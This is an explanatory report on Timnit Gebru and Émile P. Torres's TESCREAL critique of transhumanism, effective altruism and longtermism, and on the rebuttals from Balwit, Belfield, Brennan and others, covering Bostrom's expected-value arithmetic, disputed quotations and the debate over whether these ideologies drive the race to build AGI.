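# The TESCREAL critique by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, and the replies from effective altruists and rationalists

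## Who Gebru and Torres are, and the movements they criticise

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements that deal with technology, reasoning and the future of humanity: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They see the seven as one connected family, which they call the TESCREAL bundle, and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), descends from eugenics and excuses harm to people alive now. AGI means an AI system that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as humans, though researchers dispute the definition. Torres had been making part of this case since 2021, against longtermism alone. Effective altruists and rationalists have published rebuttals, and have disagreed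 among themselves about whether the critics deserve a reply.

### The two critics

Torres is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who studies human extinction and existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The Nation's author page, *Émile Torres* (2026), lists four books, the latest of which is a history of thinking about human extinction.

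Torres was a believer before becoming a critic. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls that this began around 2006 with *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Torres was alarmed at first. Kurzweil had written elsewhere that a planet at Earth's stage of computing has a "better than even chance" of surviving, and Torres saw those odds as a reason not to develop the technologies. But the book gradually persuaded Torres that nobody could stop them, which led Torres to embrace them. About ten years later, Torres worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Torres now rejects the premise that the technology is inevitable.

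In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) says they were an active member of what they now call the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019, and cites a 2023 survey that ranked them sixth by number of publications on existential risk. Their 2017 book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, defended the general idea of longtermism, but by 2021 they were its best-known critic.

Gebru became known for her research on bias in AI systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a gap that a single figure for overall accuracy would have hidden.

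Gebru went on to co-lead Google's research team on ethical AI, and left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper warned that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, are expensive, harm the environment and tend to reproduce racism. According to *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview on the American news programme Democracy Now!, Google fired Gebru for writing the paper. Gebru says she was also fired for raising awareness of discrimination at work. Google's management said at the time that it had accepted her resignation.

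A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies technology together with the communities it affects and stays independent of the large companies. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), she called her own field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that the incentives behind research should not come from corporations or the military. In 2022, before the TESCREAL acronym existed, she wrote an opinion piece for *Wired* against effective altruism and its influence over AI safety.

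### The seven movements

Globaia, a science-visualisation group, has summarised Gebru and Torres's account of the seven movements for a general audience. It cautions that people associated with these movements do not all believe everything that goes under the name, and this caution applies to the rest of this report.

Transhumanism, the oldest of these movements, wants people to develop and use technologies that enhance them. The writer Ozy Brennan's examples in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* range from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, but the first organised form of transhumanism was extropianism, a libertarian variety that Max More and Tom Morrow launched in 1988. Extropians used "extropy", their opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. They wanted it to grow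 without limit, and they trusted free markets more than governments to bring that about.

Singularitarians believe that accelerating technology is leading to a break in human history, the Singularity, and want to bring it about and make it go well. The word "Singularitarianism" dates from 1991. In his 2005 bestseller, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects it by 2045. Many others use "Singularity" to mean the point at which AI overtakes the human mind and starts to improve itself.

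Modern cosmists expect humans to merge with their machines, spread to the stars and eventually re-engineer the universe. Their main text is *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". The movement is called "modern" to distinguish it from an older Russian school of the same name.

The other three began as ways of reasoning or giving and did not focus on any particular technology. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the site he founded in 2009, not the philosophy of Descartes. Its members try to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many have concluded that advanced AI is the problem most worth their effort.

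Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped found it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011. The movement's first major cause was global poverty.

Longtermism, which came out of the same Oxford circle in the late 2010s, holds that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued for a stronger form, in which effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today, because so many people might live then. One estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts digital people living in computer simulations, is 10<sup>58</sup>. A person can accept the first form without accepting that the far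 future outweighs nearly everything else. The two are easy to confuse, and Globaia's summary defines longtermism by something close to the strong form.

### Where they overlap and where they do not

Outsiders often run effective altruism, longtermism and worry about AI together. Two imaginary people help to separate them.

The first gives a tenth of her income to charities that distribute bed nets against malaria, and gives to no other causes. She chose them because the evidence suggested her money would save more lives there than anywhere else she looked. She is a fairly typical effective altruist for the movement's early years, and she can be one without having any view about the far future or AI.

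The second works full time on preventing an AI catastrophe. He may be a longtermist, moved by all the generations that extinction would prevent. But he need not be. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected toll of 400 million, and he can leave future generations out of the sum entirely. He may never have had anything to do with effective altruism either. Longtermism would change his reasoning in a different case, where he put the chance at one in a billion. The expected toll among the living would then be about eight people, and only the vast number of possible future lives could still make the work look urgent. (Some longtermists, for their part, work on pandemics or nuclear war and leave AI to others.)

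So the three ideas are logically separate, but the people and institutions behind them are much less so. In Globaia's lists of leading figures, Bostrom appears under four of the seven movements and Yudkowsky under three. Effective altruism's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, has put technical AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommendations. Torres even writes that in Silicon Valley effective altruism "means 'longtermism'", limiting the claim to Silicon Valley to exclude people like the malaria donor. This overlap does not show that the movements share beliefs, but it does explain why an observer might suspect that they do.

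### The exchange in dates

- **2021:** Torres publishes a mini-book against longtermism, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and essays on the same theme in the magazines *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*.
- **March 2023:** The acronym appears in public for the first time. Gebru and Torres had coined it while Torres was curating a series on modern eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*
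- **14 April 2024:** The journal *First Monday* publishes their joint paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", which traces the motives for building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises it.
- **2024:** *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, publishes Brennan's reply, which questions whether the label tells anyone anything.

### The critics in late 2026

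On 30 September 2026 the Right Livelihood foundation in Stockholm named Gebru one of the four laureates of its prize, which journalists often call the "alternative Nobel". The foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026). She has also written a book, *Deep Unlearning*, which is part autobiography and part manifesto.

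Gebru used the attention to argue against talk of extinction. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

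She gave a longer version in November to the podcaster Gil Duran. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she describes asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human and that AI could. He was using a narrower definition of existential risk than Gebru, one that counted only the death of everyone. She now takes such warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if its present builders control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. Her argument is about who profits from the warnings. The size of the danger has to be argued separately, because people can also profit from a true warning.

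Torres publishes mainly through the *Realtime Techpocalypse Newsletter*, which reached its first anniversary in July 2026. In the 2 November issue, Torres pleaded with journalists, arguing that they keep giving space to figures such as Bostrom without knowing where their ideas come from. On 3 December, in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) discussed AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that count morally. Torres fears that utilitarians inside the AI companies will persuade lawmakers to grant AI models moral standing, and that this would become a pretext for putting human needs second.

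Torres (2026) writes in *Humor and Dread* that a book on the TESCREAL movement has been more or less finished since April, but that the publisher, Bloomsbury, cannot bring it out before spring 2028. In the same issue, Torres announced a plan for an "anti-TESCREAL institute", which might itself publish the book. Torres was then in talks with about fifteen academics and activists and had a small amount of money to start with. After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, Torres hoped the institute could reach the young progressives entering Congress. As of 9 November, the institute had no name or website.

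## Torres's case against longtermism and the replies to it

Torres followed the mini-book *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* with two sharper critiques of longtermism, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (*Current Affairs*, July 2021) and *Against longtermism* (*Aeon*, October 2021). In the *Aeon* essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

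Torres has no quarrel with concern for future generations, and writes in *Current Affairs* that people matter equally whenever they live. The quarrel is with a line of reasoning that Torres finds in Bostrom, Ord, Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. It goes roughly like this:

1. What matters most is that humanity fulfils its long-term potential.
2. That potential consists of turning humans into enhanced "posthumans", settling space and, in the spirit of total utilitarianism, creating as many happy people as possible. (Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so that adding happy people makes the world better.)
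3. So much value lies ahead that losing it would be worse than any disaster from which humanity could recover.
4. Poverty, climate change and even world wars therefore shrink to almost nothing, and a leader who believed this could justify nearly any act that made the loss slightly less likely.
5. Reaching that future takes advanced technology, which is also the likeliest cause of extinction, so longtermism defeats itself.

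Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, answered the mini-book in March 2021 with *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, answered the two essays that December in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Another employee of the institute wrote a reply to the *Aeon* essay.

### What "potential" includes

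Balwit objects that Torres leaves "potential" abstract. She uses the word to mean the people who would get to live if humanity survived, whatever lives they chose. She says longtermists agree far more about what to avoid (extinction, or a surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow) than about what to build afterwards, and that transhumanism is a fringe view among them.

The other institute employee thinks Torres has confused longtermism with technological utopianism. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, years after the Bostrom papers that Torres quotes, and meant it to fit any view about how best to improve the far future. The employee imagines someone who cares only that exactly one jar of Marmite exists. Even this person could be a longtermist, because the far future contains many more years in which there might be exactly one jar.

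Torres can point to Bostrom, who wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", and to Ord, who wrote that keeping humanity forever as it is "may also squander our legacy". Balwit reads both passages as defences of choice, because they warn against ruling out change permanently. In reply, Torres (2022) described in *A Harmful Idea* a world whose people give up dangerous technology and live in small green communities, where everyone owns a kitten and watches the sunsets, and argued that longtermism would count this, too, as an existential catastrophe.

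Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe. Belfield concedes much of Torres's criticism of Bostrom, but argues that Ord changed the definition. Ord wants humanity to hold a "long reflection" before it does anything irreversible. If people then decided to stay on Earth and never enhance themselves, longtermists need not regard anything as lost. Torres therefore describes Bostrom accurately and Ord less so, although Ord's remark about squandering suggests he hopes people will choose otherwise.

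Balwit says that neither she nor Bostrom is a utilitarian. In the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill say they do not assume consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. Torres replies that total utilitarianism still supplies the simplest argument for longtermism and underlies most of that paper. Both points can be true, since a view can be compatible with many moral theories and still draw most of its support from one of them.

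### Bostrom's arithmetic

The calculation comes from a paper Bostrom published in 2013. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and that each life lasts a century. That makes 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Now suppose that someone can cut the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A millionth is 10<sup>−6</sup> and a percentage point is 10<sup>−2</sup>, so the cut is 10<sup>−8</sup>. The expected number of lives saved is

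10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million.

This matches Bostrom's wording, "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". The philosopher David Thorstad quotes that phrase at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series on how such estimates become inflated. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

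Torres prefers to quote a larger version, in which there is a 1% chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people and an almost unimaginably small cut in risk outweighs the lives of billions of people alive today. But the smaller version gives the result Torres objects to without counting any simulated posthumans. Belfield similarly argues that trillions of people are still to come even if humanity never leaves Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. With one trillion future people, the smaller version's cut in risk would be worth 10,000 lives.

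The result depends on several assumptions. One is that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. Another is that the value of lives adds up, however many there are. A third is that a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives is as good as saving the expected number for certain. Many philosophers who accept ordinary expected-value reasoning balk at the third, because it also implies that you should hand your wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward, a problem they call Pascal's mugging.

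Bostrom also assumes in his calculation that humanity will have the whole billion years ahead of it once it escapes the danger. If every century instead carried a one-in-five risk of extinction, humanity, having survived this century, could expect about five more (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), or five billion lives at Bostrom's rate of a billion per century. The same cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 50 lives, rather than Bostrom's 100 million. Ord expects the danger to pass within a few centuries, which would bring the large numbers back, but that is a forecast about technology and politics, not an ethical claim.

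Belfield calls the tiny probabilities an example of Bostrom, in his early work, putting his case in a "very counterintuitive way", and says the real numbers are probably much bigger. Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks good policies, such as strong arms control, could cut it by 1–10%. Lowering the chance of extinction by even one percentage point would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. This is a much better argument than the one Torres attacks, but it depends on Ord's estimates, and even the institute employee calls the method behind them dubious.

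### Saving a life and creating one

Torres's most basic objection is to the first of those assumptions. In *Current Affairs*, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises the chance that 10<sup>14</sup> people will come to exist by a millionth of a percentage point. The expected number of people is the same for both, so Torres argues that the two philosophers would have to toss a coin.

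Torres later added two hypothetical cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy builds a device that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only total wellbeing matters, and both cases lose the same amount of it, Joey and Suzy have done equally bad things. Torres finds that absurd because someone who was never born cannot bleed, starve or regret anything.

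Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone alive discovered they were sterile. People would grieve for the children they could not have, but she thinks it would also be bad that nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies that this absence of people would be bad.

Some people who disliked the essays still thought this objection was strong. David Mathers, commenting under Balwit's post, suggested that longtermists had stopped noticing how strong it was, partly because it was so familiar and partly because Torres's tone put them off. Another commenter answered that longtermism does not require total utilitarianism, and that every theory about creating people has implications that almost nobody likes. A third thought this reply dismissed the objection too quickly, because most longtermists in practice want to prevent extinction, usually because they value the lives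 that would otherwise never happen.

The third commenter seems right, but the objection has to be stronger than Mathers made it. He said that saving a life matters *more* than creating one. Even if it matters a thousand times more, Bostrom's 100 million lives would still count as much as saving 100,000 existing people, which is an enormous benefit from reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. To reject this argument, a critic has to hold that the chance to create happy people gives no reason to act, or that no number of them could outweigh someone already alive. Torres seems to hold something like this.

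Even then, part of longtermism still holds. Andreas Mogensen argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that the long-run future can matter overwhelmingly even if we have no moral reason to create happy people but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. Someone with this view might work to prevent a permanent dictatorship, but would have much less reason to prevent a painless extinction, beyond the harm to those who died in it.

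### Climate change and other recoverable disasters

Torres opens the *Current Affairs* essay by quoting Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, as saying that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres then asks why Tallinn thinks climate change is not an existential risk. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Phil Torres’ article* (Torres published as Phil at the time) pointed out that Tallinn had already said when it would be one.

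Balwit thinks that Torres runs three questions together:

- **Value:** do longtermists care about climate change? She says they do, and that they have helped send millions of dollars to climate charities.
- **Fact:** could it cause extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers? Longtermists disagree. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, against one in ten for AI.
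- **Words:** should people call it an existential risk? That follows from the factual answer and the definition. Calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not excuse the murder.

Torres's rejoinder resolves much of the disagreement. Torres denies ever having said that longtermists do not care about climate change at all, and tentatively agrees that climate change is unlikely to stop humanity from reaching the future Bostrom describes. Torres objects to the framework precisely because a disaster can kill millions and still fall outside the category that gets priority.

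Balwit's best answer is that longtermists are asking where the next dollar does most good, not how society should divide its whole budget. By her figures, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, while all longtermist causes together received about $200 million. Someone could want the world to spend far more on climate change and still send their own money elsewhere. Torres's rejoinder breaks off before reaching this part of Balwit's post.

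The rest of the dispute is about Torres's quotations. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom describes a collapse of civilisation from which people could rebuild as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres ends the quotation there. Bostrom's next sentence keeps the distinction but adds that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replied that this addition plays almost no role in Bostrom's thinking.

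That is a fair account of Bostrom's priorities. Elsewhere he warns in his own voice against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", which Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped inspire effective altruism, called harsh language. But it is unfair to Bostrom's attitude. A reader who sees only the first sentence will think he regards the collapse of civilisation as a minor matter, when in the next sentence he says the opposite.

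Torres also starts the quotation about global warming slightly too late, leaving out Bostrom's statement that the forecasts "might well justify a range of mitigation policies". Bostrom then cites an estimate that unchecked warming would do as much damage as permanently cutting consumption per person by 5–20%. He calls this a huge harm, but says that other influences on economic growth will far outweigh it. Restoring the missing words makes him sound less callous, but doesn't fix the passage's main weakness, which is that he measures the harm by a world average. World output per person rose by 860% in the twentieth century, but a similar rise in this one would do little for people in the Maldives who had lost their islands to the sea.

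Two more of Torres's quotations from Bostrom omit context. In Torres's version, Bostrom tells everyone to put existential risk first, second, third and fourth, but Torres leaves out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". And when Bostrom calls moderate warming "endurable", he is using a technical term that means the victim survives. In the grid of risks in his *Existential Risks* (2002), a stolen car is endurable for its owner and a thinning ozone layer is endurable for humanity.

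One quotation, from Greaves and MacAskill, was accurate but out of date. They wrote that people evaluating actions could often ignore, in the first instance, all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Commenters in the forum thread noted that a revised version of the paper omits that sentence.

### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

The most damaging quotation comes from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead notes that richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger "ripple effects". He says that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life is about equally important in rich and poor countries, but it now seems more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important", other things being equal.

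Torres introduces this as a claim that we should "care more about people in rich countries". Torres says that it supports white supremacy as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley uses the term, meaning a system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, whatever anyone in it believes about race.

Balwit calls this a particularly egregious case of selective quotation, but *Current Affairs* printed the passage at some length, including the words "other things being equal." The context she adds shows that Beckstead was comparing the effects of saving different people and held that their lives are worth the same in themselves. Other things are also far from equal, because saving a life costs much less in a poor country. If it cost a thousand times as much in a rich one, the ripple effects would have to be a thousand times larger before a donor should switch to rich countries.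 Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to global poverty charities from a graduate stipend of about $20,000 a year.

So "care more about" misstates the passage, but Torres's fallback argument is better. Torres argues that a theory that would favour the rich if the costs were equal is wrong, just as a theory that recommended killing babies would be wrong even if there were always practical reasons not to do it. Neither Beckstead's generosity nor Belfield's reply that the real beneficiaries would be future generations answers this argument. A longtermist has to either accept the conclusion and explain why it is tolerable, or dispute the guess that rich countries' innovations do more for the far future.

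The passage alone is not enough to support the racial charge. Beckstead ranks countries by productivity, and a commenter on Belfield's post observed that the rich ones include Singapore, Qatar and Taiwan.

### Could longtermism justify an atrocity?

Torres's main illustration comes from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström. In it, the head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives, while Germany's population is a little over 80 million.

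Häggström generally supports longtermism and told the story to warn against misapplying it. In the thread on the *Current Affairs* essay, he complained that Torres had again used his work to give "the misleading impression" that he shared Torres's opposition, even after they had corresponded at length about it in 2020. The complaint is justified for that essay, where Torres presents him only as someone who has "disquietingly noted" the danger. The *Aeon* essay, three months later, mentions that he tends to speak favourably of longtermism, though Torres finds this perplexing. Häggström's support for longtermism doesn't weaken the example and, if anything, makes it more telling.

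The institute employee replies that the president has made a mistake by longtermism's own standards, because the one-in-a-million figure is a guess and destroying Germany could start a wider nuclear war and so make extinction more likely. That is probably true, but it only counts against this particular massacre. Someone who wants massacres ruled out needs a moral limit that applies whatever the expected benefit.

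Balwit says that longtermists have such limits, or at least things that serve a similar purpose. Many give weight to several moral theories, some have written about the danger that following expected value leads to fanaticism, and their organisations tell people not to cause harm even for a good cause. Belfield adds that the objection is old and applies to all consequentialist ethics, and that longtermism need not be consequentialist. These replies defend most longtermists well. They also imply that the safeguards come from outside the calculation, which is why Torres worries about a politician who adopts the calculation without them.

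There is some evidence that the worry goes beyond thought experiments. Torres points out that Bostrom has discussed both pre-emptive force and worldwide surveillance as ways to prevent a catastrophe. Belfield rejects the surveillance on practical grounds. He argues that states and large companies have created most of the danger so far, so watching every individual would bring little benefit. Longtermism does not oblige him to endorse the policy.

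### Stopping the technology

Torres concludes that longtermism is self-defeating. The chance of human extinction within a century, Torres writes, was negligible two centuries ago but is now perhaps 15–25% because of technology. Humanity will need advanced technology to escape the Sun in a billion years or so, but in Torres's view it is far more likely to destroy itself with that technology first. Torres therefore argues that the sensible course would be to slow or halt the development of dangerous technology.

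Balwit agrees about the danger, and says many longtermists would slow technology down if they could. She does not think they can, and she argues that trying to stop it would also lose them the chance to steer it, for example by working with the safety teams at AI companies or by developing vaccines and other defences faster than weapons. Belfield also assumes that technological progress is hard or impossible to stop, but grants that a reasonable person could question this. Torres now questions it, having once accepted Kurzweil's technologies on the same grounds.

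Another EA Forum commenter thought that Torres had not faced the consequences of halting technology, which would probably include giving up economic growth and making huge political changes. The commenter doubted that most people would accept this, especially in the Global South, on whose behalf Torres often writes.

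## The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it

The paper that Gebru and Torres published in *First Monday* on 14 April 2024 is mostly about the AI industry, whereas Torres's 2021 essays attacked an ethical theory. They observe that earlier attempts to build AGI largely failed and did harm, yet a growing number of organisations are trying again. They ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI.

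According to Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres used three kinds of source: the writings of leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on its projects and finances, and scholarship on the history of eugenics, transhumanism and related subjects.

### The paper's argument

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with traits they valued to have children and stopping people they considered unfit from having them. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Second-wave eugenicists say they do not share the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and offer the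 TESCREAL bundle as their example.

They find four things that the seven movements have in common:

- Roots and members. All seven have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and people such as Altman and Musk fit under several of the names at once.
- A vision of utopia and doom, as in many religions. AGI will either solve every problem or, if its values differ from ours, destroy us. Prominent people who warn of the second outcome still think the first is worth the risk.
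- Discriminatory attitudes. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by key figures, and point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his writing on race and intelligence.
- Influence and money. Current and former billionaires, among them Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI does four kinds of harm. Companies build "unscoped" systems, which have no defined task and which nobody can test properly. These systems use enormous resources, and the damage falls mostly on marginalised groups. Companies describe software as humanlike, which lets them avoid answering for the workers they exploit and the users they deceive. And a company racing towards AGI can call itself an "AI safety" organisation while it releases unsafe products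 and gathers power.

Gebru and Torres advise researchers to give up on the "everything system" and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems." They say the ideologies drive the AGI race, but add that some people involved in it do not hold them, a caveat their critics often miss.

Some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms would hold even if their history were wrong. For example, a data centre uses the same amount of electricity whatever its owner believes. But their claims about motives, intellectual ancestry, present attitudes and testing each need separate evidence.

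### Do these ideas drive the race?

The TESCREAL ideologies certainly helped to start the race to build AGI. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres goes further in *TESCREAL*, a later entry for an Oxford research encyclopedia, claiming that techno-utopian ideologies "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" the race. Torres also argues there that other critics study the consequences of AI, such as deepfakes and exploited workers, while the TESCREAL framework deals with the root causes.

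Another critique of the industry, *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), instead traces AGI to technical and commercial decisions by particular firms, and to the investors and incentives behind them. On this account, the grand story about human destiny makes it seem that nobody chose any of this. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly treats AGI as a story that makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

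The evidence that TESCREAL beliefs launched the race to build AGI is much better than the evidence that they sustain it. If every AI executive stopped believing in a posthuman future, they would still have investors to repay, rivals to beat and customers willing to pay for software that writes code. The tens of billions of dollars don't show that the beliefs sustain the race either, because the money went to the TESCREAL bundle as a whole. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, has also spent heavily on global health work, such as malaria nets, that does nothing to advance AGI.

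Torres could answer that investors would never have backed such a strange project if believers had not first made it respectable. That may well be true, but it only shows that the ideology helped start the race. Someone who wants to stop the race now might do better to study its finances.

### Shared premises or a shared creed

Brennan's essay in *Asterisk* begins by conceding that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen share several assumptions. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI will do much to determine it, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause, while Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it have blood on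 their hands.

Brennan compares the groups labeled TESCREAL to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant visiting America would notice that both parties believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to understand the argument between them. "TESCREAL" can help an outsider understand Silicon Valley in the same way. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as a creed, as if anyone who accepted one of the seven ideas accepted the rest. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without having any interest in becoming posthuman.

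Torres denied this in a FAQ at about the time of Brennan's essay, writing that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare "would not count as TESCREALists". In September 2026 Torres gave a simpler definition on social media, saying that a TESCREAList is "just someone who accepts the Silicon Valley worldview"; *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres 2026) reproduces it. This answers Brennan's complaint, but if the word means whatever worldview Silicon Valley has, then TESCREALists are powerful in Silicon Valley by definition, and the history of the seven ideologies adds little to the argument.

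James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made a harsher version of the objection in a June 2023 Medium essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes is a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist. He and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elites, but say that Gebru and Torres have built a conspiracy framework by drawing connections between people. They argue that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics leave out, and that condemning all of them discourages the left from thinking about the future.

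Hughes and Sennesh's point about progressive wings is good, because a history that includes only the libertarians will make transhumanism look libertarian. Their charge of "conspiracy" is less fair to the 2024 paper, which relies largely on published writings and reported donations and allows that some people have no idea they are near the bundle. Torres's newsletter gives the charge more support. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres describes the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as "what appears to be a coordinated effort" among TESCREAL people.

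### Yudkowsky and Torres on stopping AI

Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both inside the TESCREAL bundle but want opposite policies. Yudkowsky wants nearly the same policy as Torres, a critic of the bundle. Both want AI development halted, and Torres has supported a moratorium that might be permanent.

Torres thinks the resemblance is superficial. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In a review for Truthdig, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres says the book's title leaves out the words "in the near future". In Torres's view, Yudkowsky and Soares would be happy to build a superintelligence once they knew how to control it, because they want it to bring about a posthuman future.

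Torres therefore now thinks that a superintelligence that escaped control might kill everyone, but that a controlled one, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky first imagined it, would help a new species replace us. This is why Torres calls the traditional aims of AI safety "pro-extinctionist". In the September newsletter, Torres argues that "alignment" simply means bringing about the TESCREAL utopia, since Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers anything that would prevent that utopia.

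That oversimplifies the field today. Many researchers use "alignment" to mean only that a system does what its users or developers intend, and a person can work on that without wanting to replace anybody. Torres does limit the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived". The charge is stronger against Yudkowsky himself, because he has written of wanting a "glorious transhumanist future". Whether that future would count as extinction depends on whether you think humanity ends when people choose to change into something else.

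For the next few decades, though, Torres and Yudkowsky could accept the same treaty. But Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting one that would permit military strikes on countries developing dangerous AI, even if they had nuclear weapons. Brennan replies that nearly everything one nuclear power does to another, including helping Ukraine, carries some risk of nuclear war, and asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without any threat of force. Torres should answer that question, as should anyone else who wants a worldwide ban.

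### What Brennan thinks the quarrel is about

Much of the danger Torres sees in the bundle comes from thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person could be better than giving an unimaginable number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan suspects that Torres is really objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of such cases. Most ethicists ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of theirs, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger.

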